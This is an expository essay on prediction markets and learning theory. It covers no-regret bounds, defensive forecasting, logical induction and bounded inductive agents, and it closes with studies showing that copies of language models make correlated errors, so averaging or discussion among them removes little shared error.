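Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, show that a broad class of prediction markets can be read as learning algorithms, with each trade serving as a training example. They also point out that we shouldn't expect such an algorithm to have a low total loss if none of its experts performs well. Arora and colleagues' regret bound holds even when the experts are "arbitrarily correlated", but it only limits how much worse the learner does than the best expert, and correlated experts may all be making the same mistake.

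Suppose the true chance of Yes is 30%. Selection can only favor the most accurate trader present, so the price settles at Carl's 50%. Regret always stays below 1.10. But the average log loss of a 50% forecast is about 0.08 higher than that of a 30% forecast, a difference of about 82 after a thousand rounds. Anyone who has kept count of the results can predict the error, so the market isn't efficient relative to them, even though it has done almost as well as its best trader.

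In a market, a newcomer who thinks the probability is 30% could gradually correct the price. For a lone learner, the equivalent of a newcomer is a new hypothesis, and applying Bayes' rule to the hypotheses it already has can't produce one. The rule only multiplies weights, so a hypothesis that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero unless something else adds it.

Spreading the beliefs more widely solves the problem in this example, since the 100 traders in the simulation would include some who put the chance close to 30%. However, those traders all assume that the chance is the same in every round. If Yes happened every second round, the price would settle near 0.50, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could predict each result.

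A shared starting assumption can do similar damage even when the traders have different evidence. In *Interpreting prediction markets*, Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each trader starts out leaning slightly towards the coin being fair, then privately sees six flips. Their estimates of the chance of heads average about 58.6%, because the shared assumption pulls every estimate towards 50%. Adding more traders makes the average steadier but doesn't move it closer to 60%.

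In this case a single learner can beat the market. If it sees the six flips from each of a thousand traders, it has 6,000 flips, and the leaning towards fairness barely affects its answer. So pooling the evidence removes some shared biases that averaging opinions leaves. Pooling works here because the learner's hypotheses include a coin with a 60% chance of heads, and more flips wouldn't help a learner that could only consider fair coins.

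### How much of this describes a neural network?

A neural network has one current setting of its *weights* rather than a list of hypotheses with a share for each. The weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. To train the network by *gradient descent*, a program feeds it examples, measures its loss, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that loss. The program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

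We can connect this with the market by treating every possible setting of the weights as a trader. The random process that picks the network's starting weights sets each trader's initial wealth. If training followed Bayes' rule, the chance of ending at a particular setting would depend only on its initial wealth and its loss on the training data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think real networks probably don't train this way. A noisy version of gradient descent would follow Bayes' rule in principle, but it would take unrealistically long. They endorse a weaker claim, that the chance of training ending in a particular low-loss region is proportional to that region's probability under the starting distribution.

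By one estimate for Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance that weights drawn at random from the starting distribution would behave almost exactly like the trained network is about one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. An ideal Bayesian learner could overcome those odds because its regret bound depends on their logarithm, which is about 830 million, or less than 0.01 per prediction over a hundred billion predictions. But that learner would have to evaluate every possible setting of the weights, which nobody could compute, whereas gradient descent reaches the trained network by following a single path.

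The path training takes limits which settings the network can reach. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They find that the weights settle into a nearly Bayesian distribution, but the evidence counts with a different strength, and the distribution also depends on which settings are accessible from nearby ones. A good hypothesis that the network could represent may therefore have no influence, because training never reaches it.

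The networks' forecasts provide more direct evidence. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simple prediction tasks. In one task, the network saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next ball. During training, every urn came from a fixed set. A *memorizing* predictor assumes that any later urn also comes from that set, while a *generalizing* predictor allows for any mix of balls.

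A weighted average of these two predictors matched the networks' forecasts almost perfectly throughout training. The weights shifted much as traders' wealth would, except that the formula for the weights also penalized complicated predictors. The formula had three free parameters and worked even in conditions that the researchers hadn't used to fit them. They found the same pattern in a regression task and a classification task. This is good evidence that gradient descent can act like selection among hypotheses, although the tasks were tiny and the researchers knew in advance which two hypotheses to look for.

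In some of these experiments, selection also made the networks worse at new problems. With a moderate number of urns, networks first behaved like the generalizing predictor and then, after more training, like the memorizing one. Suppose the training set had two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%. A new urn has 60% red, and 30 of the first 50 balls drawn are red. The memorizing predictor is almost certain that this is the 90% urn, so it gives the next ball a 90% chance of being red. The generalizing predictor gives it about a 60% chance, in line with the fraction drawn so far. Training favors memorizing because it predicts the training urns better, and no training example penalizes its mistakes on new urns.

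The strategies inside a network also aren't separate the way traders are. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines a task that a network can solve either by using examples in its input or by recalling what it stored in its weights. It reports that the network eventually settled on a mixture of the two, and that one strategy can help another develop before displacing it. In the three-trader market, by contrast, Dina's forecasts stay the same whether or not Carl is present, and any share she gains comes from someone else.

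### Where training has no effect

Once developers freeze a network's weights and release it, selection by training loss stops. Errors that show up a month later don't change a forecasting model's next answer unless the developers retrain the model. The network may still adapt to evidence in its input, as the transformers did when they saw more balls from an urn, but it does so with the assumptions it learned in training. When the input is gone, the network loses what it learned from it, unless something else stores that information.

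Training data also can't distinguish between hypotheses that differ only on cases absent from the data. Suppose two hypotheses about wheat harvests make the same forecasts after dry springs and different ones after wet springs. If the data seen during training contain only dry springs, the hypotheses agree on the probability of every result, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. Gradient descent may favour one because it is simpler or easier to reach, but the data provide no reason to prefer the one that is right about wet springs.

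Bettors would have no results from wet springs to learn from either, but an agronomist who understood how rain affects wheat could enter the market on the first wet day and move the price before the harvest. The agronomist can also put the argument into a frozen network's input, and a capable model might use it, but nothing ensures that the model will give it the right weight.

The loss may also measure the wrong thing. Language models first learn to predict text, where the target is whatever the writer wrote next. If people often repeat a false belief, a model that repeats it as often as they do gets a lower loss than one that corrects it. Later training can reward true answers instead, but only where somebody can check them.

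### Supply chains and gradients

Another comparison between markets and neural networks, in Wentworth's *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* (2018), likens the pricing of goods in a supply chain to *backpropagation*, the method that calculates how each part of a network affects its loss. In this supply chain, one company turns natural gas into ethylene, a second turns ethylene into plastic, and a third moulds the plastic into food containers.

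Suppose that one more unit of gas yields 0.5 units of ethylene, one more unit of ethylene yields 0.8 units of plastic, and one more unit of plastic yields three containers that sell for $1 each. In a competitive market, plastic will cost $3 a unit, ethylene 0.8 × 3 = $2.40, and gas 0.5 × 2.40 = $1.20. Each price equals the value of the extra containers that one more unit would produce. Backpropagation does the same calculation, working backwards from the output and multiplying at each step by the effect of one layer on the next.

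Wentworth shows that the formulas match when the market is in equilibrium and each firm is too small to affect prices. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) extend the result to markets with many goods and prove that a market can carry out the same calculation as a simple neural network, although their market learns by moving wealth between agents rather than by backpropagation. In a later post, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, Pallavi Sudhir proves a closer match for a chain of firms. If each firm adjusts its methods to increase its profit at current prices, the combined adjustments are the same as gradient descent on the network's weights.

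These results explain how a correction can spread through a system with no central planner once something has measured the error, but they don't show that the system will find its errors. Prices guide firms towards whatever the final customer wants, and in a network the loss function takes the customer's place. If customers happily buy containers that leak, prices will help firms make more of them. Pallavi Sudhir acknowledges that the customer's preferences come from outside the model.

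A gradient also describes only small changes to the parts a network already has. In a real economy, a newcomer can build a different kind of factory that no small adjustment to the old ones would have produced. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope market-based learners could work this way, with anyone able to change any part of the system by adding a trader who profits if the change helps. They say this idea still needs formal results, and that blindly trying many traders is inefficient compared with following gradients. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, searches through the possible traders despite this inefficiency.

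## A single reasoner that no simulated trader can exploit

Bayes' rule can only change the weights of hypotheses that a learner already has, so a newcomer with a better hypothesis could still predict the learner's errors. The learner can address this by working out what bets a newcomer would make, then choosing forecasts at which those bets wouldn't make a profit. It doesn't need real traders to do this, because a betting strategy is a rule that a computer can run.

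### Finding the price where the betting stops

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, start with a single bettor. A forecaster has to give a probability *p* for some event. Before the forecast, the bettor announces a stake *S*(*p*) for every possible forecast *p*. A positive stake means buying that many $1 contracts at price *p*, and a negative stake means selling them, so the bettor gains *S*(*p*)(*y* − *p*), where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The stake must be continuous in *p*, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes it jump.

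Suppose the bettor announces *S*(*p*) = 0.7 − *p*. At a forecast of 0.5, the bettor buys 0.2 contracts, which gains 10 cents if the event happens and loses 10 cents if it doesn't. At 0.9, the bettor sells 0.2 contracts, which loses 2 cents if the event happens and gains 18 cents if it doesn't. At 0.7 the stake is zero, so the forecaster says 0.7 and the bettor gains nothing.

The forecaster can always do this:

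- If *S*(*p*) = 0 for some *p*, it chooses that *p*, and there is no bet.
- If *S*(*p*) is positive for every *p*, it chooses *p* = 1. The bettor then pays $1 for contracts that can't pay more than $1.
- If *S*(*p*) is negative for every *p*, it chooses *p* = 0. The bettor then gives away contracts for nothing.

No other case is possible, because a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must cross zero in between. So the bettor's money never grows. The proof requires no assumptions about the event, and it works even if an enemy picks the outcome after hearing the forecast.

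The forecaster can fairly move second because a lone system runs the bettor's rule itself, so it can always see the stakes in advance. In the market for the contract on the bill, the informed trader kept buying until the price reached 0.60 and then stopped. A defensive forecaster calculates the price at which trading would stop and uses it as its forecast, without going through the trades.

### Choosing the bettor

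The guarantee covers only the errors that the simulated trader looks for. A simple trader might check only whether past forecasts have been too low or too high overall, and buy or sell a fixed amount accordingly. The forecaster's best response is to forecast 100% whenever its past forecasts were too low in total and 0% whenever they were too high. The total error then never exceeds 1, however many rounds they play. But if the event is a fair coin flip, the forecaster is certain every time and wrong half the time. Its Brier score is 0.5, twice as bad as the score from always forecasting 50%.

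A defensive forecaster makes better forecasts when it faces better bettors. One bettor might bet only when the forecast is close to 30%, buying if events with that forecast have happened more than 30% of the time. With enough bettors like this, betting for and against at every forecast level, the forecaster becomes calibrated. A bettor can also use other information, such as by betting only when the forecast is near 30% and the barometer is falling. The forecaster who said 30% every morning would lose money to that bettor, so a defensive forecaster would have to use the barometer too.

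*Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* describes a defensive forecaster as "perfect relative to" the law of probability that its bettor checks. This idea is very close to relative efficiency, except that a betting rule replaces the human observer.

Vovk and colleagues also simplified the method into an algorithm called K29. For each candidate forecast, it adds up the past errors (the outcome minus the forecast), giving the most weight to rounds when the forecast was close to the candidate. A positive total means the candidate is too low. The algorithm keeps halving the range of candidates until it finds one where the weighted errors roughly cancel out.

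On 1,000 random coin flips, K29's forecasts were almost the same as those of a method that counts past results. The researchers then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, they rose towards 1 but slowed around 0.5, which had been the right forecast for the first 1,000 rounds. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a tutorial on these methods, presents them as ways to correct past mistakes rather than to see into the future.

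### A bettor whose stake jumps

A bettor can exploit the forecaster if the stake can jump as the forecast changes. For example, the bettor could buy one contract at any forecast below 0.5 and sell one at any forecast of 0.5 or more, so the stake is never zero. If the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, the bettor gains at least 50 cents every round. The statistician Philip Dawid used a sequence like this to show that no fixed forecasting method can be calibrated on every possible sequence. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), defensive forecasting grew out of attempts to respond to a similar proof by Mark Schervish in 1985.

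The forecaster can get around the problem by choosing at random between two nearby forecasts. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to decide between 0.49 and 0.50:

| Forecast | Bettor's gain if the event happens | Bettor's gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | +$0.51 | −$0.49 |
| 0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| **Average** | **+$0.005** | **+$0.005** |

The bettor now expects half a cent a round instead of 50 cents. Choosing between 0.499 and 0.500 cuts this to a twentieth of a cent. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) proves that the forecaster can keep shrinking the gap so that the bettor's total expected gain stays below any limit you like. For a yes-or-no event, two possible forecasts are always enough. But if the bettor or whoever decides the outcome can see the coin toss first, the bettor wins again.

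The other option, which logical induction takes, is to require continuous stakes. This gives up less than it seems to, because Dawid's sequence drives a defensive forecaster's answers ever closer to 0.5, and anyone who reads them to a limited number of decimal places can't tell which side of 0.5 they are on.

### Betting on theorems

Many of an AI's errors concern things it could have worked out by thinking longer. Standard probability theory describes these errors poorly. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a perfect Bayesian who accepts the rules of arithmetic must already be certain that 17 × 24 = 408 and know the 87,653rd digit of π.

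*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that can be uncertain about such facts. Every day, the reasoner puts a price between $0 and $1 on statements in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it's false. Meanwhile, a slow and reliable process proves theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might release every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner tries to get its prices right before the proofs arrive.

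A *trader* is a rule that determines how many shares to buy or sell each day, given the reasoner's prices. These amounts must change continuously with the prices. Without that condition, a statement like "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. If the price were below 50 cents, the statement would be true and traders would buy it. At 50 cents or above, it would be false and they would sell.

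A trader *exploits* the reasoner if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. Each later share earns a certain 50 cents, so the profit grows without limit.

Traders can also profit without knowing whether any particular statement is true. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of statement A at 20 cents and 10 shares of statement B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If a proof then shows that at least one of them is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody finds out which one. Carl, Ann and Dina had to forecast every event, but these traders can bet only when they see the one kind of mistake they know how to spot.

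The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to decide its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives essentially the same definition, that no such trader can make unlimited profit while taking limited risk.

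### How the algorithm meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues don't just define the criterion. They also give an algorithm that provably satisfies it, in four steps.

**The algorithm lists the traders** by pairing every possible computer program with every possible time limit of the allowed kind. If a program doesn't produce a valid set of trades in time, it makes no trades that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list, and on day *n* the algorithm runs the first *n* entries. This simulates free entry, because the algorithm eventually runs every strategy that an allowed program can express, without anyone having to think of it or approve it.

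The algorithm runs many copies of each trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, because it can't know in advance how much risk a good strategy needs to take. It shrinks a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than the copy's budget, given what the theorem prover has released so far. If a strategy never risks more than $7, for example, an $8 budget lets it trade in full.

**The reasoner combines the copies of the traders into one firm.** The copy of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(*k* + *b*). For example, trader 3 with a budget of $2 gets 1/32. These weights limit the firm's total losses to $2, so if any one copy could make unlimited profit, the firm could too.

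**It sets prices at which the firm can't profit.** This is defensive forecasting for many statements at once. A rule for adjusting prices could raise the price of every statement the firm wants to buy and lower the price of every statement it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the firm either leaves each statement alone, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, as in the three cases above.

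A computer may not be able to write those prices down exactly, so each day the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to limit the firm's gain. The limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3 and so on. The firm's total gain therefore never reaches $1, and no trader on the list can exploit the reasoner.

The proof also limits how much each trader can make. The firm gains less than $1, and the other copies can't lose it more than $2, so any one copy contributes less than $3. The firm scales down its copy of trader 3 with a budget of $2 by a factor of 32, so that trader's profit is less than 3 × 32 = $96. For trader 100 with the same budget, the limit is about $1.5 × 10^31. The theorem itself guarantees only that the profit eventually stops growing. The regret bound is similar, since a trader's starting share limits how far it can outperform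 the market.

### What the prices learn

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple argument for why such a reasoner learns. If an efficient program can spot a pattern that the prices don't reflect, "a clever trader can use that pattern to exploit the market". The reasoner can't be exploited, so its prices must come to reflect the pattern.

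For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. You can prove it for any particular input by running the program. Let statement *n* be the claim that the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2. From some day on, the reasoner will price statement *n* close to $1 by day *n*, even if running the program on input *n* would take another thousand years. Otherwise, a trader could buy the day's statement whenever its price fell below 95 cents, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and start again.

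The reasoner also learns when to stay uncertain. If no efficient trader can predict the digits very far into π, the reasoner learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7.

The reasoner's prices are calibrated in a limited sense. If it prices many statements near 80 cents, and the fraction that turn out true settles down, it will settle at about 80%. But the fraction may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements. The statements in each block are all true or all false, depending on a remote digit of π. A reasoner that can't predict the digit should price each statement at 50 cents. If a block of a billion statements then turns out true, the reasoner will look badly calibrated although it made no mistake.

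The result is stronger when answers arrive quickly enough. If an efficient program can work out how each statement turned out before the reasoner has to price the next one, the reasoner's average error goes to zero, both overall and on any subset of the statements that an efficient trader could pick out without relying on tiny price differences. In the paper's words, there is then "no efficient method for detecting a predictable bias in its beliefs". This is nearly Arbital's definition of efficiency, but relative to a class of programs instead of a person.

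### What the theorem doesn't promise

The theorem does not guarantee any useful speed of learning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to get close to $1. You could use such a program to find out whether any given statement has a proof, by searching for a proof while checking whether the price had missed one of the program's deadlines for getting close to $1. The price of a statement with no proof always settles below $1, so it would eventually miss a deadline, and one of the two searches would always finish. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether a proof exists. Learning might still be fast for particular kinds of statement.

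The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. It runs a growing list of programs every day and finds its prices by brute force, and its inventors say it has "abysmal runtime". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory doesn't give a usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about, and you can't direct it to spend its time on one important question, so it doesn't solve the problem of which errors are worth looking for.

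The theorem doesn't guarantee sensible prices on any particular day. A reasoner could price every statement at 50 cents for the first million days, then switch to the algorithm and still meet the criterion, because traders can make only a limited amount of money in that time.

The theorem also doesn't enable the reasoner to learn from answers that never arrive, and some statements of arithmetic have neither a proof nor a disproof. A trader that keeps buying shares in these statements doesn't count as exploiting the reasoner, because the shares could always turn out to be worthless and its possible losses grow without limit. Traders can still make the prices of related statements consistent with one another, but consistent prices can be wrong.

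### Choosing actions

Turning these prices into decisions is hard. An agent that compares its options needs to estimate the outcome of each, but it only sees the outcome of the option it takes, so bets about the others never settle.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, deal with this by judging advice only on what happens when the agent follows it. In each round, the agent chooses an option and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a fixed payment and a payment equal to a distant binary digit of π.

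A *boundedly rational inductive agent* must meet two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and the rewards from those tests must fall short of what the hypothesis promised by a total that grows without limit.

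Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Suppose the fixed payment is 0.6, and one hypothesis recommends the digit of π and promises 0.9. Each time it wins, it pays 0.9 and gets 0.5 back on average, so it soon runs out of money. A hypothesis that recommends the fixed payment and promises 0.6 breaks even and can keep winning.

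Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so new and bankrupt ones can always try again eventually. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, so the long-run loss from these experiments is negligible, but a hypothesis may have to wait a very long time for its next try. In the paper's example of an allowance, hypothesis number *i* gets 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. If the honest hypothesis bids 0.6 every time, hypothesis 10 would have to save for more than 10²⁵ rounds to outbid it. Other allowances could shorten the wait, but the guarantee still holds only in the limit.

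In that limit, if an efficient program can identify an option that always pays at least 0.6, the agent earns at least 0.6 on average. If the agent can't predict the digits of π, it learns to bet on them only when the fixed payment is below 0.5.

The agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it covers, though the extra amount can be small. Otherwise, one of those hypotheses could compute what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never test it, which breaks the second condition. Arbital required that a superintelligence be able to have any useful thought that its observers could have. These agents need more than that, because they must be able to run every hypothesis in the class and still have some computing power left over.

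### From the theorem to a real AI

These results show that a single system can, in principle, be efficient relative to a large class of traders, because it can simulate their bets, their losses and the arrival of new traders. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call the main results on logical induction and on boundedly rational inductive agents "specific and precise formulations of the Efficient Market Hypothesis".

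I think this is the best theoretical answer to the doubt about the market comparison, but it doesn't quite cover human observers. A person's method might correspond to a program so far down the list that the system would take longer than the age of the universe to reach it. People can also know things that the system doesn't. The agronomist may have walked through the wheat field that morning, and the system couldn't learn what the wheat looked like from simulated trading. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner could also bet on observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image, but it would still need access to the webcam.

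No deployed AI is known to work this way. Training by gradient descent doesn't list possible traders and keep adjusting the network until none of them could profit. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a more practical version that would cover a narrow subject, use a limited set of fast traders, and find roughly stable prices by gradient descent. They left open whether it would work.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a similar approach for language models. It would train a model against traders with limited computing power, who look for bets that the model would accept based on its own probabilities but lose whatever happens. The paper reports that earlier work measured such inconsistencies or suggested penalties for them, but did not train a model against a bettor that learns. This training could make a model's answers more consistent with each other. But if a model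 consistently overestimates wheat harvests by 10%, the traders have nothing to exploit until someone measures the harvests.

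## Why copies of one model do not check each other

A developer who can't run every possible trader could instead run the same model many times, which takes less computation, and let the copies vote, argue or trade. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies often answer the same question differently, and a thousand of them might look a lot like a market from outside.

Averaging the copies' answers removes their random differences. But if the wheat forecaster predicts 10% too high after wet springs, so do all its copies, and a copy that shares an error has no reason to bet against it. Averaging doesn't cancel these *correlated errors*, which tend to occur on the same questions and in the same direction.

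### How much averaging can remove

Suppose *N* forecasters answer many questions. Each forecaster's errors average zero and have variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation *r*. To find the variance of their average, square the sum of the *N* errors. This gives *N* terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth σ² on average, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms in which it multiplies somebody else's, each worth *r*σ². Dividing by *N*² gives:

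variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*σ²] / *N*² = σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

You can think of each error as the sum of a shared part with variance *r*σ² and a private part with variance (1 − *r*)σ². Averaging shrinks the private part towards zero but does not change the shared part.

The *effective number of forecasters* is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate as the group's average. The average of *M* independent forecasters has variance σ²/*M*. Setting this equal to the formula above gives *M* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

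| Number of copies | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 4.55 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| **Limit, 1/*r*** | 5.00 | 1.43 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.7, ten copies count as about 1.4 forecasters, and no number of copies can pass 1/0.7, or 1.43.

The result is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, gave some intuition for why one more correlated expert usually adds so little. Human professionals have the same problem to some degree. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) fits a model with equal correlations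 to professional forecasters' errors and finds that each extra forecaster improves the average by much less than the one before.

### Ten copies in a market

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) built a prediction market whose traders were all copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered one true answer and one false one. Ten copies traded in three rounds, in random order, and saw the current price before each trade. A copy bet on its answer only if its stated confidence was higher than the price, and bet more when the gap was larger. Each copy started with $100 and carried its balance across 50 questions, so the market included a form of selection in which copies that lost money had less to bet later.

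Over five trials, the market's answer was right 67.6% of the time, give or take 5.2 points. A copy working alone scored 70.2%, give or take 1.7. The ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that trading made the answers worse, but it also gives no sign that trading made them better.

The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the copies were all right or all wrong far more often than they would have been with independent errors. Selection presumably had little effect, since a copy that got rich was mostly lucky. Adding copies didn't help either. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies scored between 66.0% and 69.6%, and their effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

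The experiment may have raised the correlation by using TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions that a model is likely to have absorbed from its training text, and by showing each copy prices that earlier copies had moved. When Begin and colleagues ran the copies separately, the correlation was 0.59, which still makes any number of copies equivalent to at most 1.7 independent forecasters. Three other small models gave correlations between 0.61 and 0.83. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where three copies watching the same teammate were all wrong far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

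### Thirty copies, one wrong number

The market experiment gives only right and wrong answers, so it can't show how large the shared error is. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured it with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. The researchers collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models working in teams of 2 to 30 copies. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1.

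Each error is the sum of the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a remainder specific to the individual answer. For the median model, the shared part made up about 91% of the variance. By the formula, thirty copies are then equivalent to 1.1 independent forecasters. In practice, a team of thirty reduced error by only 1.7% compared with a single copy, and the largest improvement for any model was 5.4%. If each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth on every question, the improvement would have been 74% to 79%.

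The copies were independent in one sense. Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's average error on each question and found almost no correlation between what remained of two teammates' errors. Each copy was a separate draw from the same range of possible answers, but that range was centred on the wrong number. If a model's answers centre on 1,000 and the truth is 100, averaging thirty draws tends to bring the result closer to 1,000, not to 100.

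Discussion didn't move the centre. In another part of the experiment, the copies saw their teammates' answers and could revise their own over two further rounds. In teams of five, the typical spread between answers fell by 93%, and by the end at least three of the five copies usually gave exactly the same number. The shared error barely changed. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anybody else's improved by about as much. (A software fault had shown some agents misread versions of their teammates' numbers, but leaving out those teams made no difference to this result.)

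So agreement after a discussion is poor evidence of accuracy if the participants are copies. These models were fairly small and had extended reasoning switched off, and the shared error may be larger or smaller in stronger systems. But with any model, taking the mean or median of the answers leaves the shared error in place.

### Noise can look like diversity

A lower correlation between copies' errors doesn't always make the group more accurate. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total, so it falls if the shared errors shrink or if each copy becomes more erratic. If the shared variance is 0.7 and the private variance is 0.3, the correlation is 0.7, and the average of ten copies has a variance of 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73. If random noise then raises the private variance to 0.7, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the effective number of copies rises from 1.4 to 1.8, but the variance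 of the average rises to 0.77. The group looks more diverse even though it is less accurate, because the effective number compares the average with a single copy, which has become worse.

Fortuna and Bertalanič warn against this mistake. They credit a change with reducing shared error only if the shared part itself falls and the team improves. Raising the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, usually fails that test. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, but also lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 69.3%. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21 and accuracy to 61.9%. On the Fermi questions, temperature changed the error of a ten-copy team by about 1% at most.

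The same distinction matters for Begin and colleagues' main claim, that *preference training* makes copies fail together. In this training, developers give a model pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the one that people or another model preferred. The researchers compared models just before and just after this step. For Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. It rose more in a third comparison, from 0.18 to 0.64, but that model scored only 54% on two-choice questions before preference training, and a model that is nearly guessing makes mostly random errors.

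Comparing the same model before and after one step is good evidence that the step raised the correlation, but weaker evidence that it gave the models worse blind spots. Preference training also makes a model's answers less varied, which raises the correlation in the same way that a lower temperature does. And the larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1%, even though its copies became less useful as checks on each other.

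### Models from different companies

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most of which had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

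Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Better models may therefore be no better at catching each other's mistakes.

Some of the agreement has less worrying explanations. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so we should expect models to agree more often than they would by picking wrong answers at random. A faulty answer key would also create agreement, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as making the same mistake, and better models would do this more often. We can't tell from Kim and colleagues' results how much of the trend comes from such questions.

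In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models on ten sets of test questions. Some wrong answers attract many models, so they estimated each pair's expected agreement from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers. On average, pairs still agreed more than this baseline.

They also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They took the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's. The more it helps, the more patterns the two texts share. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is complete agreement, the score for shared mistakes was 0.17 among the fifth of pairs with the most patterns in common and 0.09 among the fifth with the fewest. After adjusting for ability and similarity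 of meaning, pairs whose patterns differed more tended to share fewer failures. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, but it was in the same direction on all ten tests. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models by this measure makes a group of them more accurate.

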